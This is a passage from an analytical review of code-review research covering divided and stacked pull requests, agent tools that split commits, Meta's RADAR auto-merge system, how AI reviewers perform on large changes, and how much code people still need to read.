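Twelve professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of 14, balanced for experience and for knowledge of JPacman, a Java game of about 3,000 lines that Delft University of Technology uses to teach software testing. Six people in each group already knew the program. To familiarize everyone with the code, the researchers first had them add three features to it.

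The participants then reviewed about 100 lines of edits in seven files. Some edits gave one of the enemies its artificial intelligence, and the rest were a refactoring that moved a function from the individual enemies into their shared code. The researchers chose a new feature and a refactoring because developers in an earlier study had named these as the hardest edits to review when tangled together. The researchers also planted three defects. One group reviewed everything in a single pull request, while the other reviewed the feature and the refactoring in separate pull requests. Both groups used GitHub's ordinary display, had no time limit and recorded their screens.

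The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if division had no effect.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (out of 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
| Median time to first defect | 5 min 4 s | 4 min 57 s | 0.79 |
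| Median further time to second defect | 3 min 42 s | 6 min 15 s | 0.17 |

The group with one pull request found 48% of the possible defects, and the group with two found 40%. Each group could have found 42 (14 people times 3 defects). The second defect may have taken longer to find with two pull requests because people had to close one and find their way around the other, which changed some of the same files. But only six people in each group contributed to that comparison.

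In a typical false alarm, a participant complained that the code never used a loop's variable. A comment in the code explained that the variable only counted the repetitions.

In the screen recordings, people with two pull requests opened more of the related files. They looked at these files at some point while finding 13 of their 17 defects, compared with 12 of 20 in the group with a single pull request. Di Biase and colleagues think this is the main reason people with two pull requests raised fewer false alarms. It could explain the mistake of one participant with a single pull request, who wrongly said that only one class used a certain function and would have seen otherwise by opening the other classes. But three of the six false alarms in the single-pull-request group came from people who had looked at related files, so the explanation is incomplete.

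The questions about understanding were probably too easy to reveal a difference. Participants rated four statements about the purpose of the edits, such as whether they included a refactoring, and both groups generally rated them correctly. Participants given two pull requests thought the edits were better separated and structured, but not easier to understand or navigate.

### What a study of 28 people can rule out

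With so few participants, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers found an average of 1.43 defects each with one pull request and 1.21 with two. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of dividing the change runs from 0.8 fewer defects per person to 0.4 more, or from 27 percentage points lower effectiveness to 13 points higher. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in effectiveness from 48% to 60% would have required about 70 people in each group.

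The experiment's evidence that dividing a change reduces false alarms is also weaker than it looks, though division may well reduce them. The published averages and standard deviations imply that six people reviewing the undivided change raised one false alarm each, compared with one person reviewing the divided change. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If division affected none of the six outcomes in the table, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 26%.

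The p-value of 0.4 doesn't support the paper's conclusion that dividing a change also leads to more suggested improvements. The number of suggestions varied widely among people with two pull requests, so a few reviewers who made many suggestions could account for much of the gap.

The undivided pull request was also short, at about 100 lines, well below the usual limit of 200 to 400. The experiment therefore tests whether separating two purposes helps when a change is already small. Di Biase and colleagues say the results could differ for larger changes or for people who review many changes a day.

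### User studies that favoured division

Four years earlier, Tao and Kim had found that people answered questions about tangled changes better when they saw the changes in parts. Their participants were 18 computer science students, mostly at master's or doctoral level. The 12 changes came from real projects and averaged 38 changed lines, with a range of 7 to 98. A website listed either the files in each change or its two to five parts. Each student reviewed six changes by file and six by part, so differences in ability between students had less influence on the result.

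Students scored an average of 9.40 when they reviewed by part and 7.94 when they reviewed by file (p = 0.01). Reviewing by part also took longer (40.6 minutes compared with 35.9), but this difference could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the extra time may explain some of the higher scores, because the score per minute rose by only about 5%.

Most questions tested understanding. For example, students had to describe the problems a change addressed or find edits that didn't fit a pattern. The list of parts may have revealed some of the answers, since it showed how many parts a change had and which edits stood apart from the rest. One question asked whether a change contained a mistake, but Tao and Kim report only total scores, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers find more defects in divided changes.

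The conditions were also favourable, because Tao and Kim used only changes that their method had divided exactly as people would. Reviewers might do worse when a tool divides a change incorrectly. Tao and Kim planned to test this by showing people changes that a tool had split even though each addressed a single issue.

Di Biase and colleagues tested whether Tao and Kim's findings held up, and found no improvement in understanding. The two results are compatible, since di Biase and colleagues asked easy questions and had few participants. The studies also divided changes differently. Tao and Kim's students could switch between parts within a single review, whereas di Biase and colleagues' participants had to open separate pull requests. Grouping related edits on the screen may provide the benefit without creating more pull requests.

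Barnett and colleagues' Microsoft study, *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, relied on developers' opinions. The 20 participants judged how the tool had divided changes they had written themselves. Most thought the division would help reviewers, and some asked to use the tool in their own reviews. This suggests that developers would accept such a tool, but the participants already knew how their edits fitted together, so they were poorly placed to judge what someone new to the code would miss.

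*Decomposing Composite Changes for Code Review and Regression Test* (2019) describes ChgCutter, a tool that builds a version of the program containing only one group of related edits. It also picks out the tests that those edits affect, so a reviewer can run each part separately. Professional engineers at PayPal found it helpful for understanding and checking tangled changes. The abstract has no result on whether they found more defects with it.

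### Why small changes can do better than divided ones

Reviewers did better on a small change in Baum and colleagues' experiment, but not on a divided change in di Biase and colleagues' experiment. Reading time per line may explain the difference.

| What people reviewed | Lines | Mean seconds per line | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (Baum and colleagues) | 31 | 16.5 | 59% |
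| Search feature (Baum and colleagues) | 233 | 6.9 | 35% |
| Refactoring (Baum and colleagues) | 490 | 2.9 | 35% |
| One pull request (di Biase and colleagues) | About 100 | 8.5 | 48% |
| Two pull requests (di Biase and colleagues) | About 100 in total | 8.0 | 40% |

(The two experiments used different defects, so the percentages are comparable only within each experiment.)

Baum and colleagues' participants read the small change far more slowly than the large ones, while di Biase and colleagues' participants spent about the same time per line on divided and undivided edits. Both results make sense if reviewers do well on small changes mainly because they spend more time on each line. The simple search model also predicts that dividing a change won't help when time per line stays the same.

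Reviewers may not give each piece of a divided change the attention they would give a small change on its own. Baum and colleagues' participants reviewed the small change at the start of the session, but someone opening the eighth piece of a large feature late in the afternoon may hurry through it, as they would through the last files of a single large change.

Dividing a change could still help in ways that di Biase and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal. If large changes overload a reviewer's memory, smaller pieces might help even at the same reading speed, but the experiment's 100 lines may have been too few to overload anyone. Fregnan and colleagues found that people caught one defect much more often when its file came first in the list. Dividing a ten-file change into five pieces puts five files first instead of one, but the experiment used only two pieces, so this effect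 would have been small.

These studies all divided changes that mixed several purposes, so none tested a stack that splits a single feature. Division is most likely to do harm when a delocalized defect spans two pieces that different people review, and the studies don't cover that case.

A better experiment would take a change of about 1,000 lines and present it both whole and split into five pieces, with the same defects planted in both versions. At least one defect would depend on code in two of the pieces. Some reviewers would choose how long to spend, and others would have a fixed total time. If division helped only the first group, the benefit would probably come from reviewers choosing to read more slowly. If it also helped the second group, smaller pieces would be helping reviewers find more defects in the same time.

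### What happens to stacks in real projects

The largest study of stacks measures delays and extra work but not defects. Belhouchette and colleagues examined 29,580 relation chains (Gerrit's name for stacks) in 15 projects from OpenStack, Wikimedia and ONAP, a telecoms software project. In most of these projects, half of the chains contained just two changes.

Changes in chains took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as solo changes of similar size, and went through 1.5 times as many revisions. The extra time may include waiting for the changes below and for automated tests to run again, so it isn't necessarily reading time. Changes in the middle of a chain usually took longest, as they can be waiting for the change below while holding up the one above.

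The figure of 2.6 combines very different results. ONAP changes of under 100 lines showed almost no gap. Wikimedia's pattern is more unusual. The table shows the median hours from a change's first upload until the project merged or abandoned it.

| Lines changed | In a chain | Solo |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 29 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 30 to 99 | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| 100 to 999 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
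| 1,000 or more | 59.2 | 0.4 |

Very small changes finished sooner in chains than on their own. Half of the solo changes with at least 1,000 lines finished within about 23 minutes, far too quickly for anyone to have read them carefully. Many may have been generated files or other routine updates. If so, the fact that large changes took much longer in chains than alone reflects which changes developers submit alone more than any delay caused by chaining.

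Of the changes in chains, 33.5% came to depend on a different change, or on none, before they merged. The share was 25% in OpenStack and 50% in ONAP. Most often, the developer detached a change from one that was still under review. Moving a change can be worthwhile if it lets finished work merge sooner, but reviewers may have to reread more.

Activity on the first change in a chain also correlated with activity on the later ones, typically at 0.61 for review time, 0.60 for the number of discussion messages and 0.43 for revisions. In one OpenStack chain, the first change went through 38 revisions, and each of the 14 later changes that were merged also needed further review.

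Belhouchette and colleagues recommend that reviewers concentrate on the first change, and suggest that the later ones in that chain would probably have needed less work if the first had gone more smoothly. That is possible, but a hard task can cause long discussions at every stage, however well people review the first change. Part of the correlation in review time also arises because later changes can't merge until the first one does. Reviewing the first change early still seems sensible, since problems there can force the author to redo everything built on it.

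The 2.6-fold difference is also only an association. Developers probably use chains for more complicated work, and matching changes by size doesn't make them equally difficult. Belhouchette and colleagues mention this problem.

The study also compares a 200-line change in a chain with a different 200-line change outside one. A team deciding whether to divide a 600-line feature needs to know how long the whole feature takes as one change and as three changes of 200 lines. Even if each piece takes longer than a change of the same size outside a chain, the feature could finish sooner when divided because people can review several pieces at once.

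It is also unclear whether reviewers look more closely at changes in chains. According to the paper's text, these changes received more comments on specific lines of code in OpenStack, but the paper's table shows the opposite for most sizes. For changes of 30 to 99 lines, for example, the median was 4 comments for those in chains and 15 for solo changes.

### Agents make dividing cheap, but not reading

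Authors have had good reason to avoid dividing their changes, since separating the edits and keeping each version working takes time. Agents can now do much of this work. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a tool that divides an agent's finished work into an ordered series of commits. An agent proposes the groups and their order. The tool then applies the commits one at a time and checks after each one that the project's tests can still load. If they can't, it tries a different order, then asks the agent to revise the plan up to twice, and merges neighbouring commits only if those steps fail.

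For example, suppose an agent changes a program's default storage system in two edits. One replaces the old system with the new one in a list of available systems, and the other selects the new system. If these edits go into separate commits, the program fails after the first commit, whichever edit it contains, because the program selects a system that isn't on the list. RucTangle's check detects this, so the two edits end up in one commit.

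The researchers ran RucTangle on 131 sets of edits by Claude Opus 4.6, which typically added about 350 lines and deleted 26. It produced a median of eight commits and took an average of 276 seconds. The tests loaded after every commit, whereas 21% to 37% of the series from four other methods contained at least one version in which they did not. Tests that load can still fail, but on average only 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had broken at some point in RucTangle's series, compared with 16% to 32% for the other methods.

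With less than five minutes of computing, the tool can do most of the author's work of dividing a change, but a person reading those 376 lines at 200 lines an hour would still need almost two hours, however they were divided. Easier rebasing could even add to the reading if authors revise the lower changes in a stack more often and reviewers have to reread the ones above.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the divided versions helped AI agents repair mistakes. They took 453 sets of agent-written edits that had caused working tests to fail, and asked other models to fix them. With RucTangle's commits, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of four other models tested on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse.

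The repairing model was also told which commit had probably caused the failure, so not all of this improvement came from division. Two other division methods supplied commits without this clue and raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. In one attempt, a misleading commit description made the repairing agent repeatedly doubt a correct fix. An agent's descriptions of the pieces could mislead human reviewers too.

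The task also differs from review because the models already knew which tests were failing, while a reviewer has to notice a defect nobody has pointed out. The experiment is better evidence that small commits help after a defect has passed review. With eight commits, a developer can find the faulty one in three tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that can't contain the cause. Undoing one small commit is also usually easier than undoing the whole feature.

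As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have divided agent-written changes and counted the defects that human reviewers found. There also appear to be no company data comparing how often teams revert divided and undivided agent-written changes. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment, but it will vary the information that accompanies the code, not how the code is divided.

### Size limits and small batches

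A team can also refuse changes above a certain size. Reviewers familiar with such limits tend to consider them helpful, but there is little evidence of how the limits affect review effectiveness. The closest evidence comes from the trial of Pomona at Bloomberg, but Williams and colleagues do not report the defects that reviewers missed or whether the team later reverted any of the changes.

Of the 32 pull requests the team merged, 25 received no comments or other interaction beyond the required approval. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes were easy to review. That is plausible for such simple tasks, but reviewers who had stopped reading carefully would also approve changes quickly and without comment.

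The team also received little code. The 39 pull requests averaged 58 changed lines, which comes to about 2,250 lines over 55 working days, or 41 lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read all of it in a little over 11 hours. The team deliberately kept the volume this low. In the survey of engineers who didn't use Pomona, 8 out of 12 said they were willing to review two or three such pull requests a week.

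The trial therefore combined small changes with a small total volume, and doesn't show how well small changes work without a cap on volume. If a team's agents wrote 2,000 lines a day in pieces of Pomona's average size, reviewers would receive about 35 pull requests daily. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would still take ten hours, plus time to get oriented in each one.

A line limit can also force bad divisions. Under Bloomberg's new limit of 100 lines, the developer of the online shop would have to split the 500-line rename into at least five changes, although a reviewer could check it as one. The gift-card code and its tests might end up in separate changes. A limit works better as a prompt to ask whether a change has more than one purpose, with exceptions for repetitive edits. Williams and colleagues also see the weakness of counting lines and call for better ways to estimate the effort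 a review will take.

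## Reserving human reading for the riskier changes

Dividing a change leaves people with just as many lines to read. A team can also give reviewers more time per line by letting them skip some of the code and relying on automated checks for those parts.

Whether people then find more defects depends on where the defects are. In the earlier example, a team's monthly code tripled and now contains 300 defects. According to the search model, its reviewers find 84 of them by reading everything at 600 lines an hour. In the same time, they could read a third of the code at 200 lines an hour and find 63% of the defects in that third. If defects are spread evenly, they would find only 63 this way, fewer than by skimming everything. Reading selectively finds more only if the chosen third contains more than about 45% of the defects.

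Skipping routine code can also save less time than expected, because such code is quick to read. Baum and colleagues' participants read the refactoring at about 1,230 lines an hour. A team that stopped reading 10,000 lines of similar code would save about eight hours, enough to read 1,600 lines at 200 lines an hour.

### How RADAR decides what people can skip

Meta, where developers' output of code has roughly tripled, built a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to merge low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe its stages:

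1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. It separates people's changes from those made by fixed scripts, by scripts that use a language model, and by Meta's RACER agent. Engineers approve a fixed script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the language-model review.
2. It applies eligibility rules. RACER works from a stored prompt for each kind of chore, and each prompt needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Human authors need enough experience and an on-call role. Open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules always go to a person.
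3. Fixed checks look for problems such as banned phrases, protected files and unacceptable test results.
4. A machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause harm, mainly a production incident. Changes from trusted RACER prompts qualify if they are among the safest 50%. The usual limit is 20% for other AI tools and 5% for people.
5. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security flaw or a high review effort sends the change to a person.
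6. Automated validation runs before the change merges. Changes by AI tools also wait for a set period in which a person can reject them. Human authors can merge at once and get a review afterwards, and RADAR waives even that review if the change meets stricter criteria.

The language model can approve a large but trivial clean-up, which a simple line limit would block.

### Low-risk changes should cause fewer incidents anyway

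RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Its changes are reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and cause incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

These comparisons don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With a score that accurate, flagged changes would have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest (60 ÷ 10 compared with 40 ÷ 90), even if people reviewed every change the same way.

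The paper also calculates its rates out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If nobody merged those either, the revert rate among merged changes would be about 54% of the rate for other changes, not a third.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. This is the paper's most direct evidence on what human review would have added, but it relies on hindsight and leaves out defects that caused no incident. Randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers would be a better test.

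Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%. If it instead means a 330% increase in speed, changes close 4.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 77%. Either way, low-risk changes might have closed sooner than others even without RADAR.

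Another Meta system, ARCTIC, has a less reassuring revert rate. It lets some authors merge a change after reviewing it themselves with AI help. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) reports a revert rate of 0.33% for these changes, compared with 0.17% for standard ones, although Meta attributed no defects to the self-reviewed changes. Only 78 authors a week were completing these self-reviews by late spring 2026, so a handful of reverts could explain the difference.

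ARCTIC also tries to reduce reading within a change by highlighting the code that most needs attention. In a test on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a problem, at least one of the top five highlights marked the problem's location in only 9.8% of changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Someone who read only the highlighted code would usually have missed the known problem, although some highlights may have marked other real defects. The test used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better.

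### Large changes are harder for AI reviewers too

If AI reviewers are to check the code that people skip, it matters how well they handle large changes. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of change size multiplied the odds of catching the bug by 0.59. For example, a reviewer with a 70% chance of catching a bug in an average-sized change would have a 58% chance in a change one standard deviation larger.

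The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most misses weren't caused by skipping files. Raising one small model's effort setting from low to maximum increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. The table shows Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of known issues the model found with the share of its comments that were correct.

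| Lines in the change | Changes tested | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

The sharp drop at 50 lines mostly reflects the difference between planted and real bugs. 100 of the changes were artificial examples of at most 40 lines, each with a planted bug. The other 50 came from real projects, and all but two of those were in the bottom two rows. The scores on real changes may also be too low, because Kumar and colleagues counted code as buggy if a bug fix removed or altered it, even though the fixes also included formatting and refactoring.

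*SWR-Bench* (2025) compares pull requests by the number of known issues instead of lines. An AI reviewer using Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38.35% of the issues in pull requests with one issue, but only 8.88% in those with five or more. That is about 0.38 issues found when there was one and 0.44 if there were exactly five, so the reviewer found about the same number however many there were. The share of its comments that were correct also stayed about the same. This reviewer made a single pass through each pull request, whereas newer systems can keep searching.

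Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that assigns more agents to larger changes. Anthropic reports that the system finds problems in 84% of the company's pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. That is fewer than 7.5 problems per thousand lines in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. As with the Cisco chart, these densities don't show whether the system misses more in large changes.

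Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but it is a reliable false-alarm rate only if they checked every finding and marked all the incorrect ones.

Extra information about the program doesn't always help AI reviewers. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight models shown just the edits detected only 15% to 31% of the issues that people had raised. All eight did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the edits and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as test signatures. (A token is a word or part of one.) The paper suggests that long prompts dilute the models' attention, but 500 extra tokens seem too few for length alone to explain the result.

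### AI comments as a filter before human review

An AI reviewer that misses many bugs can still help by catching some before a person reads the code. Human reviewers had caught about half the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark before merging, and the best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the rest. Together they found 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the AI reviewer alone.

That total assumes people would still catch everything they caught without AI, and that someone would act on every correct AI comment. Neither assumption is certain. In the controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI reviews didn't help experts find more serious issues, and Newman and colleagues found no sign that reviewers who used AI had an easier time keeping up.

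Zhong and colleagues found that open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. A suggestion that developers don't adopt isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody may still have spent time reading it. The AI suggestions they did adopt were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human ones.

The subject and style of the comments may be part of the problem. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that 30.8% of AI comments were about best practices, compared with 7.2% of human comments, and 2.0% were about security, compared with 19.1%. This exaggerates the difference, because the human sample included only comments that led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included ignored comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers were more likely to act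 on AI comments that were concise or consisted largely of code.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), a study of GitHub pull requests, gives more reason for pessimism about leaving review to AI. It compared agent-written pull requests that had review comments but no formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
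|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |

The lower merge rate doesn't show that the agents reviewed badly. Maintainers may not comment on a pull request they don't want, which leaves only the automatic comments. Rejecting bad code is also part of a reviewer's job, so a higher merge rate isn't always better.

The researchers attribute many of the failures to noisy comments. They used keywords and manual checks to identify comments about important problems such as crashes, security and performance. In 60.2% of the 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed, such comments made up no more than 30% of the total. But keywords can miss useful comments, and the researchers didn't calculate the same ratio for merged pull requests, which might have had just as much noise. GitHub's security scanner also reviewed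 36 of the 98, so the results aren't purely about language models.

### Do people need to read every change?

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) argues that if agents write ten times as much code and a senior engineer must inspect every line, a huge backlog will build up. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, proposes that people discuss designs and work in pairs before an agent writes the code. Automated checks would then enforce the team's decisions, and people would review only exceptions, such as major architectural changes, code that crosses a security boundary, or anything the team feels unsure about.

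Better automated checks make it more plausible than it was a few years ago to reserve human reading for the riskier changes. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best AI reviewer's detection rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Even so, automated checks support merging without human review only for narrow changes that would do little harm if they went wrong. Detection fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

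AI checks may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described the intended behavior. An agent that misunderstands its task could easily write a description that misleads the AI reviewer in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations that began with an AI reviewer commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

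Houck defends human review mainly because it spreads knowledge, teaches junior engineers and gives a team shared ownership of its program. He also reports that developers want AI to point out problems but not to merge code or take final responsibility. But he praises RADAR for saving human attention for the changes that need it most, so his position doesn't require people to read every change.

Laycock replies that a pull request is a poor place to teach or discuss architecture because the work is already finished, and that pairing would do both earlier. This is a good argument against relying on review for those purposes, but a design discussion can't show whether the agent followed the design. Someone or something still has to compare the code with what the team wanted.

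Skipping review could also make later reviews worse. In a theory based on 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shallow review leaves people with a poorer understanding of the program, which makes the next change harder to review. If so, a team that reads only risky changes might gradually lose the knowledge it needs to judge them. The theory summarises what practitioners believe and hasn't been tested. Requiring people to approve every change wouldn't solve the problem if they approve most of them after a quick skim.

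Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may lose knowledge. They consider the trade-off favourable so far because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review, but say this could change as the system covers more code.

How much a team should read also depends on what it is building. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A weekend project with no users needs much less human review than a payment system. Osmani also cites data from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, showing a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without any review as teams adopted AI more heavily. Osmani thinks this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing. It is surely better for teams to choose which changes to leave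 unread than to skip reviews because they have fallen behind.

A series of harmless-looking edits can add up to a bad design, as the subquery patches at Apache DataFusion did. A team that judges each patch separately, such as by a risk score, could easily miss this. A team that leaves small changes unread could still look over all the changes to a component together every few weeks.
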